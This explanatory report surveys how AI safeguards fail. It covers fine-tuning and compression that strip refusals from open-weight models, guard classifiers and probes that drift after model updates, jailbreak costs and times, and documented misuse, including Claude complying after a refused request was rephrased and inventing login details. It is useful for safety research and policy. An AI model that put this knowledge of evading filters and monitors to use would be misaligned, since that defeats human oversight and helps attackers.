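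All 21 models lost their safeguards to at least one method. Each model's worst score, where higher means less safe, was above 0.74, and undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral-7B-Instruct went from 0.64 before tampering to 0.90 after it, and its score had limited room to rise because the model was never very safe. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, malicious methods averaged 0.85 and harmless fine-tuning averaged 0.35. The fine-tuning figure also comes from the most damaging settings in the search, so a typical business would probably see less damage.

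When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on lost ability, one method cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to help with anything but be of little use to a criminal. Within the limit, though, attackers could have a model that is both compliant and capable. Smaller experiments suggest that a model's size doesn't protect it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

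Removing safeguards is also cheap compared with building a model. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200.

### Attempts to make refusals stick

Some developers try to train models whose refusals survive tampering, for instance by simulating attacks during training. Papers that propose such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

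Hossain and colleagues' own tests were also discouraging. A published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence called TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro score had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack. They then tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. The table shows the harm scores for the cases that improved most clearly.

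| Defence and model | Weak attack, no defence | Weak attack, tuned defence | Strong attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.82 or more |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.82 or more |
| TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.82 or more |

The weak attack resembles an accident, such as a few bad examples in a large set of ordinary data. Defences of this kind may therefore be useful to businesses that fine-tune in good faith, although they did very little against someone determined to remove the safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

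Developers seldom publish tampering tests of their own models, and safety scores for an unaltered model do not show how it will behave after others modify it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no tampering results in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. It also says it is unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to tampering to create a meaningful barrier.

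### Compression

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the memory a model needs to about a quarter, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. A model with 8 billion parameters shrinks from roughly 16 gigabytes to 4, small enough for many home computers. The rounding changes almost every weight slightly. Most answers stay much the same, but when a model was only just refusing a request, these small changes can be enough to make it answer.

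*Silent Alarm* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that compressing a model usually harms its safety but sometimes strengthens refusals by accident. Moderate 4-bit compression has in some cases preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression, but other tests of 4-bit models found considerable weaknesses. A single before-and-after rate would be misleading because the result depends on the model and the compression method.

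It is also hard to tell how much compression itself contributes to the loss of safeguards. The same model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next, and almost any change to the weights could switch some answers between refusal and compliance. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) therefore compares compression with random weight changes of the same size. Without such a comparison, researchers may blame compression for an effect that any change of that size would have had.

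People who compress models mostly check whether the answers are still good. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) warns against treating quality scores as evidence that a compressed model is still safe. Often the developer tested the full-precision model, a volunteer published the compressed one, and the person running it has seen safety results only for the full-precision version. The evidence of harm is weaker for compression than for fine-tuning, but the gap in testing is similar.

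### Copies that nobody can recall

The developer cannot withdraw a downloaded copy or see what people ask it, and can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. An owner may be able to restore the refusals through training, but one who removed them on purpose has no wish to, so the developer has no way to reverse the damage.

Developers of open-weight models therefore need to do their safety work before they release the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The following month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells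 closed models in competition with Z.ai and so had an interest in the finding. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the UK and US government institutes that evaluate AI found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits. Developers could use findings like these to fix a hosted model within days, but for open models the findings are mainly useful for informing people about copies already in circulation.

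The same permanence is one of the main attractions of open models. Vonk, who usually argues for running models at home, likes that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. Businesses can keep their data on their own machines and adapt a model to their work, usually at lower cost. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues that openness prevents a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Even Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same skills as attackers. The essay *when guardrails go wrong* goes further, arguing that openness makes AI safer by exposing it to scrutiny.

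### What a copy adds

Defenders of open models also argue that the risk of a release depends on what it adds to existing tools, so one more unguarded copy changes little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill, is at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

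This argument is sound, but the comparison has to include the safeguards. An older, equally capable closed model may have guard classifiers, monitoring and account rules, and an attacker may not be able to get access to it at all. In Anthropic's tests, according to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders. GLM-5.3 therefore gave people outside that group nearly everything Mythos Preview could do on this test, though it would have added almost nothing for someone who already had an equally capable open model.

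Evidence from actual attacks is sparse. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports researcher Nathan Lambert's view that as of October 6, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is limited evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because a model run on a private computer leaves no record with its developer, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. By the end of October, many critical software flaws had been disclosed, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise. Lambert also thought the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. The increase in disclosures does not show that altered open models found the flaws.

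### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

If refusals are so easy to remove, developers could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker would then have to teach the model that material, which takes more data, time and expertise than removing a refusal.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this idea with biology. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier defences added after pretraining had withstood. Independent testers report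 that other defences withstand only several hundred steps.

The study's filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the context, so a filtered agent with a search engine may recover part of what it never learned. The models were also weak by current standards. On a multiple-choice proxy test for dangerous biology knowledge, even the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, compared with 67.3% for OLMo 2, an open model of similar size. Part of the unfiltered model's score came from guessable questions, since it got 73.3% of the questions with shortcuts right but only 43.2% of the more robust ones. Filtering may work differently in a much larger model that can infer missing facts from related science.

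*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a theoretical objection. It argues that taking information out of a model does not in itself guarantee that the model resists tampering. An attacker needs training to bring the ability back quickly, and a model that lacks a fact may still be quick to learn it. The 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* were measured for particular models and attacks, so another developer can't assume the same durability without repeating the test.

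Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 shows how much harder this is for hacking. The company found that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept the general coding tasks.

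Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts at writing a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the version without cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. The later training had therefore raised the score by 57.2 points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth.

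One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes the same skills as finding and fixing an ordinary bug. The cuts also came after K3's pretraining. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data from the beginning and targeted specialist facts, which are probably easier to withhold than a general skill.

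The Kimi comparison does not test durability, because it involves no tampering. It does put a rough limit on what an attacker could gain by tampering. Training the missing material back in might recover about those 9.5 points, and the attacker would already have the other 81% without tampering.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with models that were already available. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, although those models come with safeguards that a downloaded copy lacks. The comparison with other open models supports its case better. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who could already download it would gain nothing on these tasks by switching to K3.1 Pro. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been about five points ahead of V4.1-Flash.

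## Filters and monitors that fall out of date

Updating a model can weaken its refusals. It can also make a guard classifier, or filter, less reliable even if the filter's settings stay the same, because the model activity it takes as input has changed. A filter can also fall out of date when the model stays the same, because people start sending different kinds of prompts. Both forms of degradation are easy to miss because the filter keeps running and producing scores as before.

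### Scores, thresholds and ranking

A filter gives higher scores to prompts that look more harmful and flags those that reach a threshold chosen by whoever sets up the filter. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC is the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on the filter's threshold. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and a filter that guesses has 0.5.

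Some filters read the text of prompts and answers. Others, called activation probes, read the model's internal activity, which takes little extra computation because the model has already produced it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that the best probes for spotting hacking requests roughly matched a separate language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google used the findings when it added such probes to Gemini. But a probe, like OpenAI's activity-reading classifier, fits only one model. A company that swaps in the latest version of an open-weight model might not think to retrain the probe.

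Thresholds have to be strict because almost all prompts are harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that flagged 0.05% of exchanges with Anthropic's models in a trial on real traffic. An earlier version had flagged 0.38%, which they say limited its practical use. If an update multiplied the new filter's rate by 15, it would flag 0.75%, about twice the earlier version's rate.

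### A filter set to flag 1% of harmless prompts

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens to a probe when the model it was trained on is updated. They took 16 pairs of public models, each an older version and its successor, and trained a probe on each older model using labelled prompts. They set each probe's threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts reached it. They then ran the same test prompts through both models without changing the probe or threshold. They repeated two of the updates with a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 test cells.

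Shire and Kim counted a filter as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell by at least half. Ten cells failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed within those limits. The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when they replaced the original Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911 in that cell, and this drop of 0.0058 was the largest AUROC change in any of the 18 cells.

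Eleven failures in 18 cells probably overstates the problem for a working product. Eight of the failures came from the first nine cells, where most updates turned a raw model into a chat model. Few operators would make that change while a filter was in use. Four updates in the second group are more realistic because each replaced one finished chat model with the next release.

| Update | False-positive rate compared with before | Detection rate | AUROC | Result |
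|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 | Failed open |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1 | 2.25 times | 77.3% to 83.9% | 0.981 to 0.981 | Failed closed |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 times | 74.3% to 69.7% | 0.979 to 0.975 | Within limits |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 times | 73.2% to 74.1% | 0.978 to 0.977 | Within limits |

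The Mistral update is the dangerous one, because the filter missed almost two thirds of harmful prompts afterwards, compared with about a quarter before. It also raised far fewer false alarms, so an operator who judged it by users' complaints would have thought the update had improved it. This was the only cell that failed open, and Shire and Kim warn against generalising from it. In all ten cells that failed closed, the filter caught more harmful prompts than before. The danger there is indirect, since a filter that keeps blocking ordinary work gives its operator a reason to loosen it or turn it off.

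Training meant to make a model safer can disturb its filter more than ordinary training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the original Mistral-7B on a safety dataset and, separately, on general instructions. After the shortest round of training, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer (a stage of the model's processing) was 21 times its target with the safety data and 1.6 times with the general data. They suspect that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards the side that the filter classifies as harmful. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values could well differ in a repeat.

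All these models were open-weight and had at most 9 billion parameters, and Shire and Kim built the probes themselves. Their results show that a filter can fail this way, but not how often commercial filters do.

### Why a check on ranking misses the failure

An update that shifts every score a filter gives can make its threshold unsuitable, even if the filter still ranks prompts as well as before. In an invented example, the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those of harmful prompts follow one with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33. An update then raises every score by 1.3 or lowers every score by 1.

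| Illustrative case | Mean score, harmless | Mean score, harmful | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 4 | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| All scores rise by 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 15% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |

AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount. The false-positive rate rises sharply because the threshold sits in the thin tail of the harmless scores. When those scores rise by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold goes from 2.33 standard deviations above their mean to 1.03, and far more of them exceed it.

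Real updates shift the scores and also change their spread. For the second group of updates, Shire and Kim compared predicted and actual changes in the false-positive rate in 63 cells from several layers. Predictions based on the shift alone were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 73% of the cells. Including the change in spread raised that to 90.5%.

Model updates can also make a probe worse at ranking inputs. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls a probe stale if its AUROC drops by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. In tests on two open-weight models, fine-tuning caused a drop of at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases, depending on the method, and quantization did so in about 2%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. But by Duan's criteria, none of Shire and Kim's 18 cells was stale, not even the one that lost half its detections.

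A recount catches most of the failures that the ranking check misses. The operator keeps the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and counts how many the filter now flags, which requires no new labels. If 10 out of 1,000 reached the threshold before and 150 do now, the filter has failed closed. If none do, it may have failed open. Across 156 cells from different layers in the first group of updates, the recount detected 93.6% of the threshold failures, while a check based on Duan's criteria detected 1.9%. The recount also gave a false warning in about 11% of the cells with no failure, which is acceptable when a warning only leads to a closer look.

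### Resetting the threshold

The operator can repair the filter with the same stored prompts by picking a new threshold that 1% of their new scores reach. In all nine cells of the first group, this brought the false-positive rate to within 2% of its target. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.63 after the upward shift would restore both rates exactly.

With real models, the detection rate may not fully recover. For the original Mistral-7B, it was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Duan tested a different repair, which translates the new model's internal activity back into the old model's terms. It fixed all 111 ranking failures. But when Shire and Kim tried two versions of it, the false-positive rate often remained well off target, so operators who use this repair still have to check the threshold.

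Resetting also requires stored prompts that nobody can tamper with. Shire and Kim found that corrupting a small part of the set could leave the reset filter catching almost no harmful prompts. A recount of harmless prompts can also miss when a filter stops recognising one kind of harm, because the overall false-positive rate can stay normal. To detect this, an operator needs a private set of labelled harmful prompts covering each kind of harm the filter is supposed to catch.

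### When the inputs change

Filters also go wrong on prompts unlike those the developer trained them on. Kramár and colleagues at Google trained probes on short prompts, then hid hacking requests in very long ones padded with whole code repositories. A standard design missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. A redesigned probe, trained on the same short prompts, missed 9% of the short attacks and 3% of the long ones. It scores small stretches of text separately, so large amounts of harmless code don't mask a few harmful lines. The researchers found this weakness in testing, but a company could suddenly create the same problem by letting customers send longer prompts.

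The best measurements over several years come from medicine, because hospitals eventually learn whether a prediction was right. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients a year on their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days, and several of its offices treat the top tenth of scores as high risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the formula that was built from 2016 data, released in January 2019 and never changed. Of the patients flagged in 2016, 18.3% were hospitalised or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. Nearly all of the fall came after 2018. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the drift added 18,288 false positives, while the formula's AUROC remained stable.

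Much of this decline is arithmetic. The score flags about 10% of patients however many are really in danger, and the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, a drop that coincided with the pandemic. Correct flags therefore went from 1.82% of all patients to 1.42%:

1.82 / 9.99 ≈ 18% and 1.42 / 9.99 ≈ 14%

The formula still detected about 48% of the patients in danger, but its flags became less reliable. Patients' use of clinics and laboratory tests also changed, yet rebuilding the formula without the affected inputs did not reduce the drift. In practice, the drift distorted a statistic on whether high-risk patients receive palliative care. Among flagged patients who had received this care, the share of false positives rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020.

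A sudden change in conditions can lead a hospital to stop using a safety monitor. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, using the same alert threshold throughout. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported too many of them. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct because the remaining patients were sicker, but there were still more alerts than the staff could use.

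A check of how well a model ranks cases can also miss slower changes for months. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, with their models and thresholds unchanged. For a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate, AUROC, a measure of ranking, was 0.82 before release, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens, declined sooner. It went from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71, on a scale where 1 is correct and lower values mean that the predictions are too extreme. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. This is useful because staff can see missing data at once, whereas some outcomes take weeks to confirm.

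A tool's performance does not always decline after deployment. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, monitored a hospital's blood-culture tool from October 2021 to September 2022. They found no sign of drift, even though the hospital was changing its COVID-19 rules and treatments almost every month and the tool's training data had included no COVID-19 patients.

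### Learning from users' reports

If inputs keep changing, users who encounter a filter's mistakes could help correct it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a way to do this without retraining the filter, which is a small language model that decides whether to allow or refuse a request. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the mistakes that users reported into written rules, and the filter receives the relevant rules when it makes its next decisions. Where similar cases need opposite answers, the system writes narrower rules. For example, coworkers can usually share information with each other, but not about a client's insurance if the recipient has no need to know.

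One mistaken report could produce a bad rule that affects many later decisions. LiSA therefore withholds a broad rule until enough reports support it. It starts with no opinion about the rule's accuracy and calculates a cautious estimate, which the true accuracy should exceed with 95% probability. For a rule with *s* supporting reports and none against, the estimate is

0.05^(1/(*s* + 1))

and it has to reach 0.55. Four reports give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule needs five reports if none contradict it.

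Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of privacy and agent-safety cases, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong refusals and wrong approvals. The average rose from 0.818 for the unaided filter to 0.962 with LiSA, and was still 0.917 when 20% of the reports were wrong. At that error rate, LiSA without its evidence requirement averaged 0.854. The closest competing method scored 0.936 with accurate reports and 0.857 with the faulty ones.

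The simulations covered five or ten days, with 50 or 60 requests a day, and the filter received a report on every mistake. Real users would report far fewer mistakes, and some kinds more than others. People whose legitimate requests are blocked have a reason to complain, but people who get the harmful help they wanted do not. Reports would therefore do more to correct a filter that blocks too much than one that allows too much. The wrong reports in the simulation were also random, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be late or systematically wrong. A group of users who all want the same rule relaxed could easily supply five matching reports.

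## People who get past the safeguards

Even when a filter is up to date and the model behind it is unaltered, people may deliberately get past both. Security researchers call a method of doing this a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak works for one kind of request, while a universal jailbreak works for many kinds. People can also misuse a model without a jailbreak, by using someone else's account or by asking for help that no control flags as harmful.

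### Why harmful requests are hard to block

A program's owner and someone planning to attack it may use the same words to ask a model to find flaws in the program. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's cybersecurity classifiers block these ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifiers should be of little use to an attacker.

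Purpose is even harder to judge in biology, because the same finding may help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and users may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science, so a control that judged their intentions perfectly would have let them through.

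A harmful project can also consist of requests that each look harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic found its safeguards worked less consistently once the developer had split the work across later sessions. A Russian procurement manager who was evading European trade controls asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, all everyday office work. Using many accounts makes such a project even harder to spot, and one producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 of them.

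Attackers can also keep trying, and small chances of success add up. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If the provider closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is only about 10%, unless the attacker opens another account. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from refusals, so the true chances of success may be higher. The risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly the provider notices repeated attempts.

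### How much effort a bypass takes

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute test safeguards by attacking them and recording how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they reported finding one in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

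In at least one comparison, between two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get past the safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, or about 40 times as long. A publicly known weakness was enough for the first system, while the second required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

Those figures are for biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. The institute saw much less progress in other areas, in some companies' models, and in open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards. Models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks resistance depends mainly on how much work a developer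 puts into its defences.

By May 2026, the institute's team had also broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking advice in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The model and the subject both differed from those in the seven-hour result, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had weakened.

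FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures models' resistance to jailbreaks in money instead of time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of attack, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with the same toolkit.

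An attack that got past Grok 4.5's safeguards in every domain tested cost $58 to develop, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Getting past Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 figure is a minimum for one method, and FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker could probably find more ways past the safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The gap between the models is probably more informative than any of the prices, because all four faced the same attacks.

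FAR.AI argues that the whole field is only as secure as its weakest model, since an attacker can try another model if one refuses. That is true of abilities that all the models share. But if the best-protected model can do something the others can't, its safeguards still matter, at least until a less protected model can do it too. The AI Security Institute similarly argues that strong defences on the leading models can give defenders time to prepare.

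### What attackers did with Claude

Tests measure how hard a model is to misuse, but most of the public evidence on what people do with it comes from AI companies' own investigations. In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. The company said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had got past Claude's safeguards and used its coding agent against about 30 companies and government agencies. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work (Smith, 2025, *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*).

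That figure warrants caution because it is Anthropic's own estimate and measures only a share of the work, and an agent can make thousands of requests that achieve little. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had extracted.

The September 2026 threat report contains many more cases. They date from December 2025 to August 2026 and cover hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

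Some of the clearest harm came from hacking. A group with apparent ties to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion network took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, including organisations connected with European political parties. According to Anthropic, none of these operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. AI mostly let a few people do work that used to take a team.

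Influence operations achieved less for their effort. A French advertising company used Claude to produce articles cheaply and published at least 8,913 of them, in about 20 languages, on some 70 fake news sites, but most drew little visible response. The operations with the widest real audiences supplied state broadcasters, which already had listeners and viewers.

In Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude why. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards.

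Only some of these cases were bypasses in the strict sense. One was an operation linked to Chinese security agencies, in which Claude refused to write a report on potential troublemakers, then produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control" after the user rephrased the request. In a related case, Claude helped over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Claude also built much of Iranian units' surveillance software, though it refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. These last two cases look more like gaps in what the safeguards covered.

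Some people instead get around the account rules with stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys, mixing the attacks with the real owners' traffic.

### Detection, bans and what they leave behind

Anthropic found most of the cases through its own investigations, but outsiders supplied some leads. A research group that tracks the Russian military company Wagner told Anthropic about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a warning from OpenAI led it to another in Kenya.

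In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The blocked request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, but the operator was back within days. The platform also began using more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

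Classifiers limited another biology project more effectively. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged the help mostly clerical. But Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not intervene because the project aimed to weaken a virus. Anthropic does not allege that any of these scientists meant harm.

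Banning a user also doesn't remove what they have already built. The Malian platform runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account ended the engineering help but left the platform in place. The group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

A company's own report, even one this detailed, has limits as evidence. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and gives no total for the misuse it found, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. The report also leaves out misuse that Anthropic failed to detect. Anthropic can't see what happens after an influence operation publishes its material, and some customers use services that keep no record of their conversations. Anthropic also estimated for itself how much Claude helped, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

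Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but attackers also had little time to use Fable 5 or to get caught. It came out on June 9, 2026, and was offline from June 12 to July 1, so the public had it for only about two of the nine months.

### Unauthorised access to a restricted model

Some models are protected mainly by limits on who may use them. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, added that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group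 still had access.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating, but not that the access happened. The report is still fairly strong evidence because, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported it. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, so no known harm followed. If the account is right, the restriction failed on its first day, and people with worse intentions might have found the same route.

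Criminals have since tried to reach unreleased models too. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that all these attempts failed, although the group did steal one AI vendor's working keys to several providers' existing models.

### How much help a bypass gives

How serious a bypass is depends on what it adds to existing tools, as with the release of an open-weight model. This was the main dispute behind the US government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the government saw a national security risk and that Anthropic publicly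 disputed this.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results hold, this bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic still trained a classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary coding work.

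Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. FAR.AI's prices mainly reflect how easy jailbreaks are to find. A $24 jailbreak could matter little if the model's answers are no better than a web search, while an expensive one could lead to serious harm.

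The best direct evidence for biology comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working alone on tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

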